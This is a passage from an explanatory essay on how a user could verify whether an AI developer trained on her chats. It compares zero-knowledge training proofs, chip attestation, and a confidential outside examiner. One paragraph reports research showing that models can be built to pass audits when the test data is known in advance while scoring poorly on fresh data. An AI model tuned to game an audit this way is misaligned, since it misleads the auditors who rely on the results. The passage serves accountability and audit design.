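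Proving how a model was trained takes a lot of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles the figures for several earlier systems. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster results by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| System | What the developer proves | Largest scale reported | Time to produce the proof |
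|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Training of a simple classifier | 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes, plus about an hour for the commitment |
| ZkAudit | Every training step | 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds a step |
| Kaizen | Every training step | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds a step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Every step of LoRA fine-tuning | 2,048 tokens a step | 16.8 seconds a step, in its smaller setting |
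| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's loss on a chosen text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

At Kaizen's speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run above would take about six months, and Kaizen's model was only a twelfth of GPT-2's size. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a faster system, zkDL, which proves the main calculations of training in tens of seconds for a network of about 10 million parameters. Commercial models are far larger and may need many thousands of steps.

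Proofs of LoRA fine-tuning are closer to practical use. Proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours, at 16.8 seconds per step, and a laptop could check the final proof in 181 milliseconds. Liao and colleagues applied their version to models of up to 13 billion parameters. But these proofs cover only the fine-tuning, so they would not reveal whether the developer had already used Keller's chat to train the original weights.

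The 13-billion-parameter result from Liang and colleagues proves nothing about which data the developer used. In the full protocol, the developer commits to its finished weights, an auditor then chooses a text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text. Their prototype timed the main operations separately, on artificial inputs, and added up the results.

That could still give Keller the scores she would need if she had planted a random string in her draft. For a model of that size, each proof takes 131 seconds, so proving the loss on her string and its 999 secret alternatives would take about 36 hours. The developer could not alter the scores or test a different model.

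It also matters whether the developer commits to its weights before it sees the test data. Luck and colleagues showed that a developer that knows the test data in advance can build a model that passes an audit with over 99% accuracy but scores under 30% on fresh examples. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable to this kind of trick. A developer that saw Keller's strings before committing to its weights could likewise adjust the model until her planted string ranked somewhere in the middle.

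The weights must also belong to the model that produced the disputed text. Luck and colleagues describe a check in which the provider publishes a commitment to the audited model and then proves that this model produced each answer. OpenAI would have had to commit to the version in use on 5 September, or keep an exact copy that it could tie to the proof.

*ZKPROV* (2025) saves time by cryptographically linking a model to an authorised dataset without proving each training step. This suits a hospital that wants to check that a model was trained on approved records. It seems less suitable for Keller, who needs to know that the developer used nothing else.

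### Hardware that signs what it ran

Some processors can produce a signed record of their own work. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the result. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature. Recent Nvidia data-centre processors have a mode that does this. Training software running in that mode could build the Merkle tree as it read each file, then sign the root together with a hash of the finished weights.

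This would connect the data to the model with far less computation than a mathematical proof, because the chip trains the model in the ordinary way. It should therefore suit much larger models, but the developer would need to run every stage on such machines, because a checkpoint from an ordinary machine would have no signed history.

It also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and defences. The developer usually controls the building where the machines are kept, and researchers with physical access have extracted signing keys from processors of this type. *ZKPROV* presents its independence from such hardware as an advantage.

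### A trusted examiner

An outside examiner who searches the data in confidence can do something that no exact hash can, which is to recognise Keller's argument after another model has rewritten it. As with the sworn statements discussed earlier, the value of the answer depends on what the examiner was able to check. The examiner would need:

- the history of every checkpoint behind the disputed model, including reward models and models that wrote training text
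- the manifests and the files themselves for each of those runs
- the code that selected, filtered, merged and rewrote the chats
- billing or activity records for the machines, to reveal runs that the developer left off the list

The examiner can run Keller's passages through the filter code and search for the output. If the developer used another model to rewrite chats, the examiner can run the passages through that model too, although the wording may differ each time. A search by meaning could then produce a short list of similar passages for a mathematician to read.

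Keller would have to submit her draft without giving the developer a fresh copy. She could first publish a hash of the whole draft, with a secret random number added, so she could later prove what she had written by that date. The passages she submits for the search should leave out the step that makes the proof work, and she would encrypt them so only the examiner could read them. The examiner would mix them with passages from other sources before running the search, so an engineer watching the machine could not tell which were hers. After the search, the examiner would delete the passages or seal any match for a court.

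Outsiders would still have to trust that the examiner was competent and independent, and that the developer had handed over the real files. A commitment can address the last concern. If the developer had published a root for each dataset when building it, the examiner could recompute the root from the files and see whether they had been changed, for example by removing private material. The examiner would still have to judge what the files contain, because hashes can't do that. Combining the examination with hashes would take much less work than proving every training step, though it could still miss a dataset that the developer had never listed and had kept out of its machine records.

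Parts of this arrangement exist, mostly because of lawsuits. The newspapers' experts searched OpenAI's data in a supervised room, and LinkedIn showed its evidence to the lawyers who were suing it. Both the experts and the lawyers were working for the plaintiffs. The published remit of the four organisations now working inside OpenAI does not include searching for a user's draft.

No frontier developer appears to publish commitments to its training data or to let users submit a draft to an outside examiner. Hashing takes too little compute to explain this, but developers may worry that a published root would help their accusers, because a developer that could not prove a draft was absent would have to explain why.
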